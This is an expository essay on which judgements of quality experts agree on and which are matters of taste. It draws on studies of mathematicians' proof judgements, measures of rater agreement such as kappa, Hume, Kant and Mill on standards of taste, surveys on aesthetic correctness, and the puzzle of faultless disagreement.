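# Which judgements of quality experts agree on and which are matters of taste

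## Verdicts of quality and how agreement between judges is measured

To judge a thing's quality is to rate it as better or worse than others of its kind. Critics judge films and wines, teachers judge essays, and referees judge research papers. Nearly everyone who knows the subject agrees on some of these judgements, while others divide people who have the same training and information. Philosophers have argued about the source of this difference since the eighteenth century, and psychologists and statisticians have measured it in many fields. The difference now also matters in practice, because companies train AI systems on records of which of two answers a person preferred.

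It is sensible to consult an expert about whether a proof is valid, but the philosopher Kölbel (2016) remarks in *Aesthetic Judge-Dependence and Expertise* that it would be odd to consult one about whether peaches taste better than strawberries. Whether a paragraph is clear falls somewhere between the two. An editor's opinion counts for more than a passer-by's, yet two good editors sometimes differ, and a paragraph that is clear to a chemist may be opaque to a lawyer.

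Mathematicians agree almost unanimously on whether some arguments are valid proofs, but they divide over others. *What do mathematicians mean by proof?* (Davies, Alcock and Jones, 2021) describes an online study in which Weber and Czocher showed nearly 100 mathematicians five arguments and asked whether each was valid. Agreement exceeded 98% on three of them, with the mathematicians accepting two ordinary textbook proofs and rejecting an argument that offered only empirical evidence. They were split on the other two, with 62% accepting a computer-assisted proof and 39% accepting a purely visual one. Two mathematicians picked at random would give the same answer about the visual proof only 52% of the time (0.39² + 0.61²), barely more than the 50% expected if each tossed a coin. Agreement between experts can therefore vary within a subject as well as between subjects.

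### Liking a thing and judging it good

A verdict is an overall judgement of how good something is, which is different from a report of liking it. People enjoy films they know to be bad and admire novels they never want to reread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) uses the example of Canary wine. Someone who finds the wine nice does not think a person who dislikes it is mistaken, but someone who calls a thing beautiful does think the opposite judgement is incorrect, even though both judgements rest on pleasure. The entry therefore places judgements of beauty midway between judgements of niceness and empirical judgements. Preferring peaches to strawberries is a matter of niceness. The clarity of a paragraph is harder to place because it depends on how readers respond, but a comprehension test could check at least part of it.

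Some evidence suggests that people other than philosophers also distinguish between liking a work and judging it good. Alvarez, Winner and colleagues (2015), in *What Gaze Fixation and Pupil Dilation Can Tell Us About Perceived Differences*, showed psychology students twelve pairs of abstract paintings, each with one by a well-known artist and one by a child, ape or monkey. The students picked the artist's painting more often than chance when asked which was the better work of art, but not when asked which they liked more. The evidence is thin, because a technical fault lost the spoken answers of 23 of the 48 students, and the question about quality always came second, on a second viewing. An earlier experiment with pairs from the same collection also found that participants tended to favour the artists' paintings on both questions.

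In ratings, too, liking and judged quality are partly separate. Haertel and Carbon (2014), in *Is this a “Fettecke” or just a “greasy corner”?*, had 17 untrained students rate 213 photographs of puzzling objects, only some of which were contemporary art. Their ratings of liking and artistic quality correlated at 0.51, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.68 among 20 art students, who rated 80 of the photographs. If anything, the art students' judgements of quality were closer to their liking, though the comparison is rough because they rated fewer pictures.

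*Prediction of beauty and liking ratings for abstract and representational paintings* raises a doubt about all such studies. When participants rate "aesthetic quality", they may only be guessing what other people will like, in which case that rating is as subjective as their rating of liking. The numbers above don't rule this out. Still, guessing what others will like is different from reporting what one likes oneself, and participants do answer the two questions differently.

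Some judgements cover a thing's overall quality, and others cover only one criterion, meaning one respect in which it can be better or worse. Clarity is one criterion, and a clear paragraph can still be dull or false. The Encyclopedia entry makes the same distinction within art, between "verdictive" judgements of beauty or merit and "substantive" judgements such as calling a line elegant or delicate. Validity, too, is only one criterion for a proof. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to predict which mathematical texts people reward with votes, prizes and acceptances. They compared models that could use only programs and written criteria with models that also learned directly from the texts. Across the mathematical tasks, the first kind fell short of the second by 8% to 26%, so the programs and written criteria did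 not capture everything mathematicians value.

Judges can give the same scores on every criterion and still reach opposite verdicts, because they can differ on how much each criterion counts towards the whole. Suppose two editors both give paragraph A 9 for accuracy and 5 for clarity, and paragraph B 6 for accuracy and 9 for clarity. If one editor weights accuracy at 0.7 and clarity at 0.3, A scores 7.8 and B scores 6.9, so that editor prefers A. If the other reverses the weights, A scores 6.2 and B scores 8.1, so that editor prefers B.

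### Three causes of disagreement

Some disagreement between two judges arises because one of them is inconsistent. If he is tired, or the previous essay was so good that this one looks worse, he may give a mark that he would change the next day. Kölbel allows for this by tying correct aesthetic judgement to how a person responds under favourable conditions, when awake, sober and not depressed. A verdict given outside those conditions can be wrong by the judge's own standards.

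Judges also disagree when one of them has missed something, through lack of skill or information. *Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018) summarises an experiment by Inglis and Alcock in which mathematicians and undergraduates decided whether arguments were valid. Every mathematician rejected the arguments that contained a clear mistake, while the undergraduates rejected them about half the time, no better than chance. The two groups did not differ significantly on arguments whose validity was debatable, so training did little to reduce disagreement except where it came from overlooking errors.

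The remaining cause is a difference of taste. Kölbel distinguishes it from the previous cause using chairs as an example. A person who has spent years comparing designs may delight in a chair because she notices differences that others miss. But two people with equal experience and equally good perception may both notice everything about the chair, and one of them may still take no pleasure in it. Differences in how people weight criteria are also differences of taste, at least when no further fact would settle which weights are right.

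Real disputes are not always easy to classify as differences of skill and information or differences of standards. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014) attributes mathematicians' disagreements about proofs to historical reasons, differences of competence, and mistakes in the arguments. Competence and mistakes are matters of skill and information. Historical change in what counts as a proof looks more like a difference of standards, and whether a standard can itself be mistaken is a philosophical question that ratings cannot answer.

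### Reliability, consensus and three ways to compute them

Reliability is how closely one judge's repeated verdicts on the same item match, while consensus is how closely different judges' independent verdicts on it match. Many papers call consensus "inter-rater reliability", which makes the two easy to confuse. Both are calculated in the same way, by comparing two columns of verdicts from either one judge on two occasions or two judges.

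The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the number of items on which two judges give the same verdict divided by the total number of items. It suits verdicts that fall into a few categories, such as valid or invalid, but it also counts matches produced by guessing.

Correlation suits scores. For scores x from one judge and y from another, with averages x̄ and ȳ,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²].

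The correlation, r, is high when the items one judge scores above his own average are those the other scores above hers, and by proportionate amounts. It runs from −1 to 1, and it doesn't change if one judge is consistently harsher than the other. If one editor gives five paragraphs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and another gives them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is 1 and the percentage agreement is zero.

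Davies and colleagues used correlation to measure consensus about short pieces of writing. They collected 175 explanations, of at most 40 words each, of what mathematicians mean by proof. Two panels, one of 29 mathematicians and one of ten people who had not studied mathematics past the age of 16, saw the explanations in pairs and said which was better. The researchers split each panel at random into halves, built a ranking from each half, correlated the two rankings, and repeated this 100 times. The median correlation was 0.68 for the mathematicians and 0.39 for the other panel. Each explanation received about the same number of judgements from both panels, so the difference does not come from extra data. Pooling several people's judgements smooths out individual quirks, so two individual mathematicians would probably agree less than the half-panel correlation of 0.68 suggests.

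Kappa corrects percentage agreement for chance. If A is the observed share of agreements and C is the share that chance alone would produce, then

kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C).

The denominator is the largest possible improvement over chance agreement, and the numerator is the improvement the judges achieved. A value of 0 means agreement at the level expected by chance, 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

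Suppose two judges compare 100 pairs of paragraphs and choose the same paragraph in 70 of them. Each judge picks the first paragraph half the time. If their choices were independent, both would pick the first in a quarter of the pairs (0.5 × 0.5) and both would pick the second in another quarter, so C is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, which means the judges' agreement is two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

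The correction for chance depends on how often each judge picks the first paragraph. If both had picked it 80% of the time, they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs, and the same 70 agreements would give a kappa of about 0.06. Percentage agreement is therefore hard to interpret without the base rates, and kappas from tasks with very different base rates are hard to compare.

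High reliability is not a sign of skill either. A teacher who gives every essay a B is perfectly reliable but doesn't distinguish good essays from bad ones. To guard against this, Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, use an index that divides discrimination (how far a judge's responses differ between different items) by inconsistency (how far they differ when the same item is repeated). They tested it on tasks with right answers. Twenty students did sums and multiplications in their heads, with each problem given twice, and their ranking by the index correlated 0.46 with their ranking by accuracy. For twelve golfers putting at a target, the correlation was 0.68. Sorting items consistently is therefore some evidence of competence, but well short of proof.

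### What one round of ratings hides

The 70 agreements in the example could have come about in different ways. Both judges may apply the same standard, with each making random mistakes on about 18 pairs in 100. They then agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.82² + 0.18², or about 70%, of pairs. Or one judge may have overlooked a factual error in 30 of the paragraphs, while the other caught them all. Or both may have noticed everything but weighted accuracy and clarity differently, and so reached different verdicts on 30 pairs. The first round produces the same 70% in each case, so telling these explanations apart requires a further step.

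| Source of the 30 disagreements | Each judge's match with his own first answers, on a repeat | Agreement between the judges once someone points out the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips by both | about 70% | about 70% |
| One judge overlooks errors | 100% | 100% |
| Different weights | 100% | 70% |

Asking judges to repeat a task exposes inconsistency, and giving them information they lacked separates oversight from taste. With repeated ratings from many people, researchers can also estimate how much of stable taste is shared and how much is personal. Without repeated ratings, they cannot tell inconsistency from personal taste. Spangher and colleagues model a preference as the sum of a checkable part, a part that people can put into words, a shared part that they cannot put into words, and a remainder labelled "noise & personal preference". Their data are real-world votes and decisions,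 and the team asked nobody to judge a text twice, so they cannot separate the noise in that remainder from the personal preference.

Low reliability also limits consensus. If one judge's first and second scores for the same work correlate at R, another's correlate at S, and their errors are independent, the correlation between the two judges cannot on average exceed √(R × S). For two editors whose repeat scores each correlate at 0.5 with their first, that limit is 0.5, even if their underlying standards are identical. Low consensus is therefore no evidence of different tastes until someone has measured reliability.

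Actual judges don't fit the table neatly. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians about one purported proof in undergraduate calculus and found substantial disagreement. Most of those who had accepted the proof did not change their minds when given a reason that other mathematicians had raised for rejecting it. Applied mathematicians were also more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Both findings fit a difference of standards better than an oversight, although stubbornness would also explain the first. Conversely, a judge who gives way after hearing an objection may have seen the point, or may only be deferring to whoever made it.

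### Agreement and correctness

Judges can agree and still be wrong. Weiss and colleagues point out that people doing hard multiplication in their heads may share a shortcut, such as rounding the numbers first. If everyone rounds 46 × 57 to 50 × 60, they will all answer 3,000, when the right answer is 2,622. In the study's data, students whose answers were closest to the group's average tended to be more accurate. Agreement was useful evidence on that task because most of the students could do arithmetic, which the researchers had to know independently.

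A verdict can also be correct without consensus. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) discusses Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about whole numbers. Mochizuki relied on his own expertise and that of his closest colleagues. Much of the rest of the profession relied on Peter Scholze, a leading number theorist who said he had found a gap. Peer review did not end the dispute, but the argument Mochizuki published either proves the conjecture or doesn't, so one side was right throughout.

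Both examples have a right answer that does not depend on who is judging. A preference between peaches and strawberries has no such answer, so if 95 people in 100 prefer strawberries, the other five are not mistaken.

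## The case for a common standard in Hume, Kant and Mill

Someone who calls *Paradise Lost* a better poem than the verse in a greetings card seems to be right about something, yet no fact independent of readers makes it better. David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) is the best-known attempt to explain how such judgements of art and writing can be right. Hume, a Scottish philosopher, thought that beauty depends entirely on human feeling, but he still wanted to show that some people's judgements of it deserve more weight than others'.

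### Hume's argument

Hume reasons in five steps:

1. Every feeling is right, because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself. Of a thousand opinions about a matter of fact only one is true, but a thousand different feelings about the same object can all be right.
2. Treating all tastes as equal nevertheless leads to absurdity in some cases. Nobody takes seriously a reader who ranks John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet, with Milton.
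3. Nature has fitted certain qualities in objects to please people, and others to displease them.
4. Some people detect those qualities better than others do.
5. The joint verdict of the people best equipped to detect them is therefore the standard of taste.

The first two claims seem to conflict, and Hume reconciles them by comparing taste with colour. Philosophers of his time held that colour exists only in the senses, but people still say an object's true colour is the one a healthy eye sees in daylight. A man with jaundice really has the sensation he reports, but nobody relies on him to judge colours. Similarly, a reader who has a fever or holds a grudge has a real feeling about a poem, but that feeling is poor evidence of how the poem affects people in a sound state.

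Hume appeals to history for the third step. Homer had pleased readers in Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier, and he still pleased readers in Paris and London in Hume's day, despite every change of government, religion and language. Fashion or authority can make a bad poet popular, but not everywhere or for long. Rules of composition are generalisations from cases like Homer's, so experience can correct them. Hume agrees with critics who faulted the Italian poet Ariosto for mixing serious and comic styles, but adds that if the mixture turned out to please readers, it could not be a fault and the rule against it would be wrong.

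The fourth step rests on a story from *Don Quixote*. Two kinsmen of Sancho Panza taste a cask of wine that is supposed to be excellent. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. The others laugh at both men until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume uses the term "delicacy of taste" for this ability to notice every ingredient, however small or mixed with others.

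The key in the story shows that there was leather and iron in the wine, but not that either made the wine worse. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, points out that something must link what the kinsmen detected to the quality of the wine, and that for Hume, general rules provide this link in art. A critic uses examples his opponent enjoys to get him to accept a principle, then shows that the same principle applies to the disputed work, where the opponent had felt nothing. Hume says the opponent must then conclude that he missed something.

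Delicacy is one of five traits that make a "true judge". The others are:

- practice, which includes reading the same work more than once, because the first reading is hurried and confused;
- comparison, because someone who has seen only crude paintings will admire them;
- freedom from prejudice, which requires the judge to forget his friendships and take up the position of the audience the work was made for;
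- strong sense, which he needs in order to see how the parts of a work fit together and whether it achieves its purpose.

Much of Hume's account fits the causes of disagreement already distinguished. The five traits mostly make up for a lack of skill or information. Hume also asks for a calm mind, a suitable time and full attention, which make a judge more consistent with himself. Any disagreement left among judges who meet all these conditions should be a difference of taste, and Hume accepts that there will be some.

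### Blameless differences and works of nearly equal merit

Hume traces the remaining disagreement to two sources, temperament and the customs of a judge's age and country. A man's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Some readers like concise writing and others like it rich. One reader is alert to every blemish, while another forgives twenty faults for one fine stroke. These last two may notice the same things but weight them differently, like the two editors who disagreed about accuracy and clarity. Hume calls preferences of temperament "innocent and unavoidable" and says that no standard can decide between them. As an example of the influence of custom, he says that French and English audiences did not enjoy a Roman comedy in which the woman at the centre of the plot never appears on stage.

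He sets one limit by counting it as a real defect, rather than a foreign custom, when a work presents vicious conduct without disapproving of it. But he offers no test for telling a vice from a custom beyond the judge's confidence in his own moral standard, and prejudiced judges have that confidence too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, the search for a standard of taste becomes the problem of deciding which disagreements are blameless.

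Hume also says that people treat tastes as equal "where the objects seem near an equality", and that the principle looks absurd only when the objects are far apart in merit. This would happen if temperament raised or lowered a reader's score for any work by up to one point on a ten-point scale. Every reader would then rank a work of merit 9 above a work of merit 5, because the closest the two scores could come is 8 and 6. But if the merits were 7 and 6.5, readers could reverse the order without making a mistake.

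If this is right, even perfect judges will agree often about works of mixed quality and much less about works that are all good. Low agreement at a competition where every wine is good would therefore not refute a common standard. It would count against the theory if skilled judges also disagreed about works that differ greatly in quality, but testing this would require a way to measure that difference without relying on the same judges.

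Hume's own sense of how far apart two writers are in quality was not reliable. As with Ogilby and Milton, he thought it absurd to rank John Bunyan, who wrote *The Pilgrim's Progress*, as the equal of the essayist Joseph Addison, whom he considered obviously far superior. Few critics would now find it absurd to rank them as equals, and many would put Bunyan first. A comparison may therefore seem absurd because of the fashion of the day.

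### The charge of circularity

Commentators have often accused Hume of arguing in a circle. In the philosopher Peter Kivy's 1967 version of the charge, good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five traits, and critics with the five traits are those who approve good works. If that were Hume's position, nobody could identify good critics without already knowing which works are good.

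Kivy replied that only two of the traits, practice and comparison, depend on knowing which works are good. An observer can recognise good sense and freedom from prejudice outside art. Kivy thought the same was true of delicacy, because Hume likened delicacy of taste to a general emotional sensitivity, and people who have one are likely to have the other.

Windsor accepts the part about good sense and prejudice but rejects the part about delicacy. Hume advised emotionally sensitive people to cultivate delicate taste as a remedy for their sufferings, which would be odd advice if they usually had it already. The two traits also differ in kind, since emotional sensitivity means reacting strongly to events and delicate taste means noticing qualities that others miss.

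Windsor's own solution relies on the test of time. Works such as Homer's have pleased many peoples over many centuries, and a historian can establish this without first deciding who the true judges were. Critics can then draw rules from those works and use the rules to identify who has delicacy. Windsor imagines two visitors to the National Gallery in London arguing about Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*. One points out that a disciple's receding hand is too large, and the other admits to having missed it. If this happens repeatedly, the second visitor has good reason to trust the first one's eye. Such a rule gives only a provisional reason, since odd proportions that spoil an Italian baroque painting may not harm a cubist one.

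This breaks the logical circle, but it relies heavily on history. Caravaggio was out of favour from the middle of the seventeenth century until the early twentieth, when the art critic Roberto Longhi helped to revive his reputation. Hume also describes admiration as spreading from people of delicate taste to everyone else, with each convert making new ones. Windsor answers that lasting and general approval is enough, whoever started it. That avoids circularity, but it doesn't show that the approval tracks merit, because a reputation that passes from person to person can also spread through prestige, schooling or luck.

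Kivy also worried that to call someone's sense "good" is already to approve of it, so Hume may only have moved the value judgement from the poem to the critic. Hume answers that everyone values good sense and an unprejudiced mind. Windsor doubts that everyone values them in a critic of every art. Some dance music may be best appreciated by people who are drunk, and the American critic Clement Greenberg was famous for judging paintings without first spending time with them. Windsor proposes that each domain has its own "world" of shared feeling, with its own marks of a good critic. This is more believable than a single human standard, but it leaves Hume's argument with no way to settle a dispute between two such worlds.

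### Whether true judges would agree with one another

If the standard is a joint verdict, it matters whether the judges ever reach one. Shelley (1994), in *Hume's Double Standard of Taste*, argues that a true judge can never be wrong, since otherwise all of them might be wrong together and their verdict could not be the standard. Hume still needs a joint verdict, on Shelley's reading, because a single judge's verdict might express a blameless preference. If two people disagree about a play and a true judge sides with the first, the second can still say that the difference is one of temperament. This becomes harder to maintain as more true judges side with the first, but one dissenting true judge would show that the difference was blameless.

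Shelley concludes that Hume's true judges are ideals, because real critics make mistakes. He supports this with a change Hume made to Cervantes's wine story. In Cervantes, the tasters only name the flavours they notice. In Hume's version, each also says that the wine would be good without that flavour, and each is partly wrong because he missed the flavour the other noticed.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shelley and Timothy Costelloe hold that ideal critics never disagree, while Paul Guyer, Stephanie Ross, Elisa Galgut and Víctor Durà-Vilà dispute this in various ways. Shelley's 1994 article is more moderate than that summary, since it allows for blameless differences. Ross argues that Hume must have meant actual people, and she suggests that critics form clusters. Hume's text gives her some support. He says that men of delicate taste are rare but easy to recognise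 in society, which suggests that he had real people in mind. He also says that even a critic can hardly avoid preferring what suits his own temperament.

Shelley himself sees a problem with making the judges ideal, which is that nobody can consult their verdicts. Anyone who wants to use Hume's standard must therefore rely on real judges, and because real judges err and disagree, a dissenting vote no longer proves that a difference is blameless. Suppose that ten critics each judge correctly nine times in ten, independently of one another, on a question with a right answer. All ten will be correct only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so in most cases at least one will dissent from the right answer by mistake.

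### Why anyone should care what ideal critics enjoy

Jerrold Levinson, an American philosopher of art, argued in 2002 that the circle had distracted people from what he called the real problem. Even if ideal critics exist and agree with one another, a person who is happy with thrillers and pop songs can still ask why she should care what those critics enjoy.

Levinson's answer begins with masterpieces, works that people have gone on appreciating across "cultural barriers" and "temporal barriers" (quoted in Blue Labyrinths, 2018). Their wide and lasting appeal suggests that they can give unusually rewarding experiences. An ideal critic is someone who can fully appreciate such works. If that critic finds another work rewarding, this is a good sign that the work has something to offer, so anyone who wants rewarding experiences has a reason to follow the critic's judgement. *A Psychological Interpretation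 of Hume's Standard of Taste* develops the same idea, treating a standard as a way to predict which works will please us most.

This is sensible advice, but it applies to some people more than others. A critic's enjoyment is a good guide for the thriller reader only if the same training would make her responses resemble the critic's. If her temperament differs from the critic's in one of the ways Hume considered blameless, she could complete that training and still prefer thrillers. The strength of Levinson's reason for her therefore depends on how much of people's taste is shared, which has to be measured.

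Levinson (2010), in *Artistic Worth and Personal Taste*, addressed a difficulty in his own position. Some artworks are better than others, but people also value their personal taste, which is part of who they are. If everyone followed the ideal critics to the end, they would all end up with the same preferences. Levinson gave three reasons why ideal critics could still differ: they would have reached their shared preferences by different routes, could choose freely among works of equal value, and would experience the same works differently.

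Riggle (2013), in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, objects that Levinson defined an aesthetic personality as a set of preferences, so neither a person's history nor the character of her experiences can make it distinctive. The proposal that people can choose freely among equally good works is a little stronger, and it resembles Hume's allowance for works close in merit. But Riggle asks why a passing wish to see one great painter today instead of another should count as part of someone's personality. In his 2013 reply, Levinson conceded that the proposals had weaknesses and that the problem might be less serious than it had seemed.

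Two years later, in *On the Aesthetic Ideal* (2015), Riggle raised a different objection, which he thinks is more serious. He imagines a man called Oliver who loves Proust, the painter Morandi and the band Radiohead, but is lukewarm about Mozart. An ideal critic invites Oliver to perfect his taste and gain access to all the beauty in the world. Oliver hesitates because he fears losing attachments that matter to his sense of who he is. He isn't trying to be unusual, and he wouldn't mind if thousands of people shared his favourites.

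Riggle argues that such attachments are part of appreciating art properly but also narrow what a person can appreciate. Nobody could love death metal, ball gowns, Proust and Hemingway all at once, so the ideal critic either fails to appreciate some things or loves nothing. He thinks the most promising reply is that the critic admires many things and loves a few, just as someone who judges a moral dispute fairly can still have friends. He doubts that this reply works, because someone who sets all attachments aside may lose something essential to appreciation.

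Riggle's objection counts more against living like an ideal critic than against using critics as a standard of merit. Oliver can agree that Mozart is the greater musician and still choose to listen to Radiohead. What he judges to be better then differs from what he likes, as it does for anyone who enjoys a film they know to be bad. Riggle allows that a critic who specialises in one art form may be a promising standard of artistic merit. His objection weakens Levinson's claim that people who love different things from ideal critics have reason to change.

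### Kant on the agreeable and the beautiful

Immanuel Kant read Hume's essay in translation, and in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) he drew a sharper line than Hume had between the agreeable and the beautiful. Canary wine, he says, is only agreeable *to* the man who likes it, but a man who calls a thing beautiful speaks for everyone. *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?* (Cova, Olivola and colleagues, 2019) quotes at length the passage in which Kant writes that such a man "demands the same delight from others". The man thinks others ought to agree and blames them if they don't; he isn't predicting that they will agree because they have agreed before.

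Since no argument can prove such a judgement, Kant had to explain how one person could demand that others share their pleasure. He argued that pleasure in the agreeable comes from personal desires and needs, which vary, while pleasure in beauty comes from the free play of mental faculties that all humans share. Riggle stresses Kant's further claim that anyone who judges a thing beautiful presupposes a "common sense", an ideal way of responding that would entitle one person to speak for all.

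Kant's claim is harder to test than Hume's. Hume expected qualified judges to agree in practice, at least on works far apart in merit, so lasting disagreement among them would count against him. For Kant, a judgement of beauty can be right even if hardly anyone shares it. As a result, his theory gives little help in a real dispute. Two people may each sincerely demand the other's agreement, but neither can show that his pleasure comes from the shared faculties rather than from a private desire he has not noticed.

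Kant did, however, make a claim about what people mean when they call something beautiful, and many later philosophers have treated it as common sense. Researchers can ask people whether that is what they mean.

### Surveys of whether verdicts of beauty can be correct

In an early study, published in 2012, Florian Cova and Nicolas Pain had 60 French undergraduates read short accounts of disagreements about facts, food and beauty, including the beauty of famous works such as the *Mona Lisa*. Most said that one party was right in the factual disputes, and most said that it made no sense to speak of right and wrong in the disputes over food or beauty. Critics replied that results from a few Parisian students prove little and that students often profess a superficial relativism.

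Cova and colleagues then asked 2,392 people. They counted 19 countries, though the places they list come to 21: nine in Europe, together with Iran, Israel, Mexico, the United States, Colombia, Brazil, China, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, India and Indonesia. Each person described something they found very beautiful and then imagined meeting someone who did not find it beautiful at all. They chose among three descriptions of the situation:

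- one of you is correct while the other is not (7% chose this);
- both of you are correct (41%);
- neither is correct, and it makes no sense to talk about correctness here (52%).

If Kant had described ordinary opinion correctly, most people should have picked the first answer. It was the least popular answer in every region, chosen by 4.8% of respondents in Europe and 22% in South and Southeast Asia. Those who chose it were less confident than the rest. The regions differed more over the other two answers. In East Asia 54% said both were correct, while in South America 69% said neither was. More educated respondents were less likely to choose the first answer, and even among those trained in philosophy only 17% did.

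One objection to the wording is that a person who says "I find this beautiful" and another who says "I don't" may both be speaking truly about themselves, so neither would be wrong. Nick Zangwill, who defends the Kantian view, has also suggested that people may hear "correct" as "justified" rather than "true". The researchers tested these possibilities with further online samples.

| What the first speaker says | People asked | Share answering that one is correct and the other is not |
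|---|---|---|
| "I find this painting very beautiful" | part of a US sample of 214 | 13% |
| "This painting is beautiful" | 103 | 23% |
| "I think that this tower is round" | the rest of the sample of 214 | 70% |

Asking about truth instead of correctness gave similar figures of 12%, 24% and 65%. The objection about wording has some force, since removing "I find" raised the share by about ten percentage points. The question is also imprecise, because nearly a third of people wouldn't say that one party was correct even about the shape of a tower. A crude correction, dividing the 23% by the 70% who gave the expected answer about the tower, raises the share to about a third, which is still a minority.

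Another defence of Kant is based on how people behave. They argue about films, distinguish good taste from bad and read critics, which would be odd if they thought nobody could be right. On this view, people tacitly treat verdicts of beauty as correct or incorrect, and the relativism they profess in surveys is a theory they have picked up. Cova and colleagues reply that the behaviour has other explanations. People may argue to change each other's attitudes or to point out features the other has missed. They may call a taste bad because of what it suggests about a person's character, as with enjoyment of racist jokes. These explanations and the Kantian one are all possible, and the surveys can't show which is right because they record only what people say when asked.

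The surveys also barely test Hume's second step. The main study asked about a single beautiful thing and one person who disagreed. It did not ask whether a reader who ranks a feeble poem with a great one is mistaken. Cova and colleagues mention earlier studies in which people were willing to call judgements of disgust true or false when the object was extremely disgusting. If the same holds for beauty, people may deny in general that there is a right answer but still insist on one in extreme cases, as Hume said they do.

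Even a unanimous survey would show only what people believe about whether judgements of beauty can be correct, and people can be wrong about that. Philosophers can still argue for a common standard, but they can't present it as what everyone already thinks.

### Mill's competent judges

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill extended the appeal to experienced judges from art to pleasures in general. He was a utilitarian, meaning that he judged actions by the happiness they produce. His predecessor Jeremy Bentham had written that, prejudice apart, the children's game of push-pin is worth as much as music and poetry. Mill wanted to keep happiness as the standard but still call some pleasures better in kind. In *Utilitarianism* (1861) he proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who know both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, and no feeling of moral duty explains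 the preference, that pleasure is the more desirable. If they would not give it up for any amount of the other, even knowing that it brings more discontent, it is superior in quality. Mill wrote that if a pig or a fool disagrees with Socrates, it is because they know only their own side of the question.

Mill's method is close to Hume's. Both start from feelings, discount those of people who lack experience, and take the verdict of the rest as the standard. When qualified judges disagree, Hume accepts that some of the disagreements are blameless and leaves those unsettled, while Mill treats the majority's verdict as final.

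People who know both kinds of pleasure don't all prefer the higher one. Plenty of well-read people spend their evenings on card games or television. Mill foresaw this objection and gave two replies. Some people choose the nearer pleasure out of weakness, just as they damage their health while knowing that health is the greater good. Others have lost the capacity for the higher pleasure, which he compared to a tender plant that dies without nourishment. Both things happen. But if Mill counts every dissenter as weak or incapacitated, the competent judges agree by definition, and their agreement is no evidence that the higher pleasure is better. He needs an independent sign of lost capacity, just as Hume needed an independent sign of delicacy. One possible sign is that a person can no longer explain what makes a poem good or pick out the better of two. A card player who can still do both is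 a competent judge, even though he prefers cards.

Majority rule doesn't help much with such a person. Suppose that 60 in 100 people who know both chess and gardening well prefer chess, and that they all give the same answer a year later. The vote shows that chess is more popular among them, but as with peaches and strawberries, it doesn't show that the minority is mistaken.

Another problem is that people who dislike something at first often stop before they know it well. Imagine that 1,000 people try opera, 900 dislike it and stop, and the other 100 go on until they know it well. Nearly all of these 100 will say that opera is better than the musicals they also know, so by Mill's test it is the higher pleasure. But that result is largely due to the 900 dropping out. Hume's practised critics are selected in the same way, since few people spend years studying an art that gives them nothing.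 A fairer test would train people chosen at random, including those who would have left, and see whether their verdicts moved in the same direction.

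## Why competent judges may differ without error

Hume allowed that some differences of taste are blameless, but he did not explain how two people can contradict each other and both be right. Philosophers have since offered two explanations. One is that a verdict depends on the judge's response, and people respond differently. The other is that judges may notice and feel much the same things but have different purposes in mind, or weigh the same merits differently.

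### The puzzle of faultless disagreement

In a faultless disagreement, one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. *Faultless Disagreement* (Kölbel, 2003) gives the example of Olivia, who thinks Matisse is a better painter than Picasso, and Felicity, who thinks Picasso is better. Both know the paintings well and have thought about the question, and most people would say neither is at fault. Some disputes about taste do involve a mistake. If a man ranks one film actress's looks above another's because he has forgotten what the other looked like, a photograph may correct him.

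A short argument seems to show that faultless disagreement is impossible. Its premises are that "Matisse is better" is true exactly when Matisse is better, and that believing something untrue is a mistake.

1. Suppose that Matisse is better. Then Felicity believes something untrue, so she has made a mistake.
2. Suppose that Matisse is not better. Then Olivia believes something untrue, so she has made a mistake.
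3. Either way one of them has made a mistake, so the disagreement is not faultless.

Nothing in the argument is specific to painting, so it applies to every disagreement. Realists accept the conclusion. Contextualists reply that Olivia and Felicity do not really disagree. Expressivists reply that neither has stated anything true or false, and relativists reply that the assumption about mistakes needs changing.

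### Realism and contextualism

According to realists, either Olivia or Felicity is wrong, even if nobody can find out which. Kölbel objects that this doesn't explain why people who disagree about the number of chairs in a room assume someone has miscounted and check again, while people who disagree about whether sardines are tasty don't look for an error.

Kölbel finds a milder realism in the philosopher Crispin Wright's *Truth and Objectivity* (1992). On this view, two people who disagree, such as Olivia and Felicity, may both have used the right methods correctly even though one of them ended up with a false belief. But it is hard to see how someone could know all the relevant facts, reason perfectly and still be wrong. Wright later proposed denying that both are free of error without asserting that one of them is mistaken. This is consistent in intuitionistic logic, where the second claim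 does not follow from the first. Kölbel replies that the proposal still gives no sense in which Olivia and Felicity are blameless.

In *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), John MacFarlane argues against realism about taste, the view that tastiness is an objective property, from how people use the word "tasty". People call a food tasty if they have tried it and like the flavour, and it would be bizarre for someone who hates durian to wonder whether it might be tasty. If realism were true, this habit would be reckless, because everyone knows that other people like different foods. People are more careful about colours. Someone who sees red where others see green suspects the lighting or his own eyes. A realist therefore has to say that everyone unjustifiably favours their own palate over other people's.

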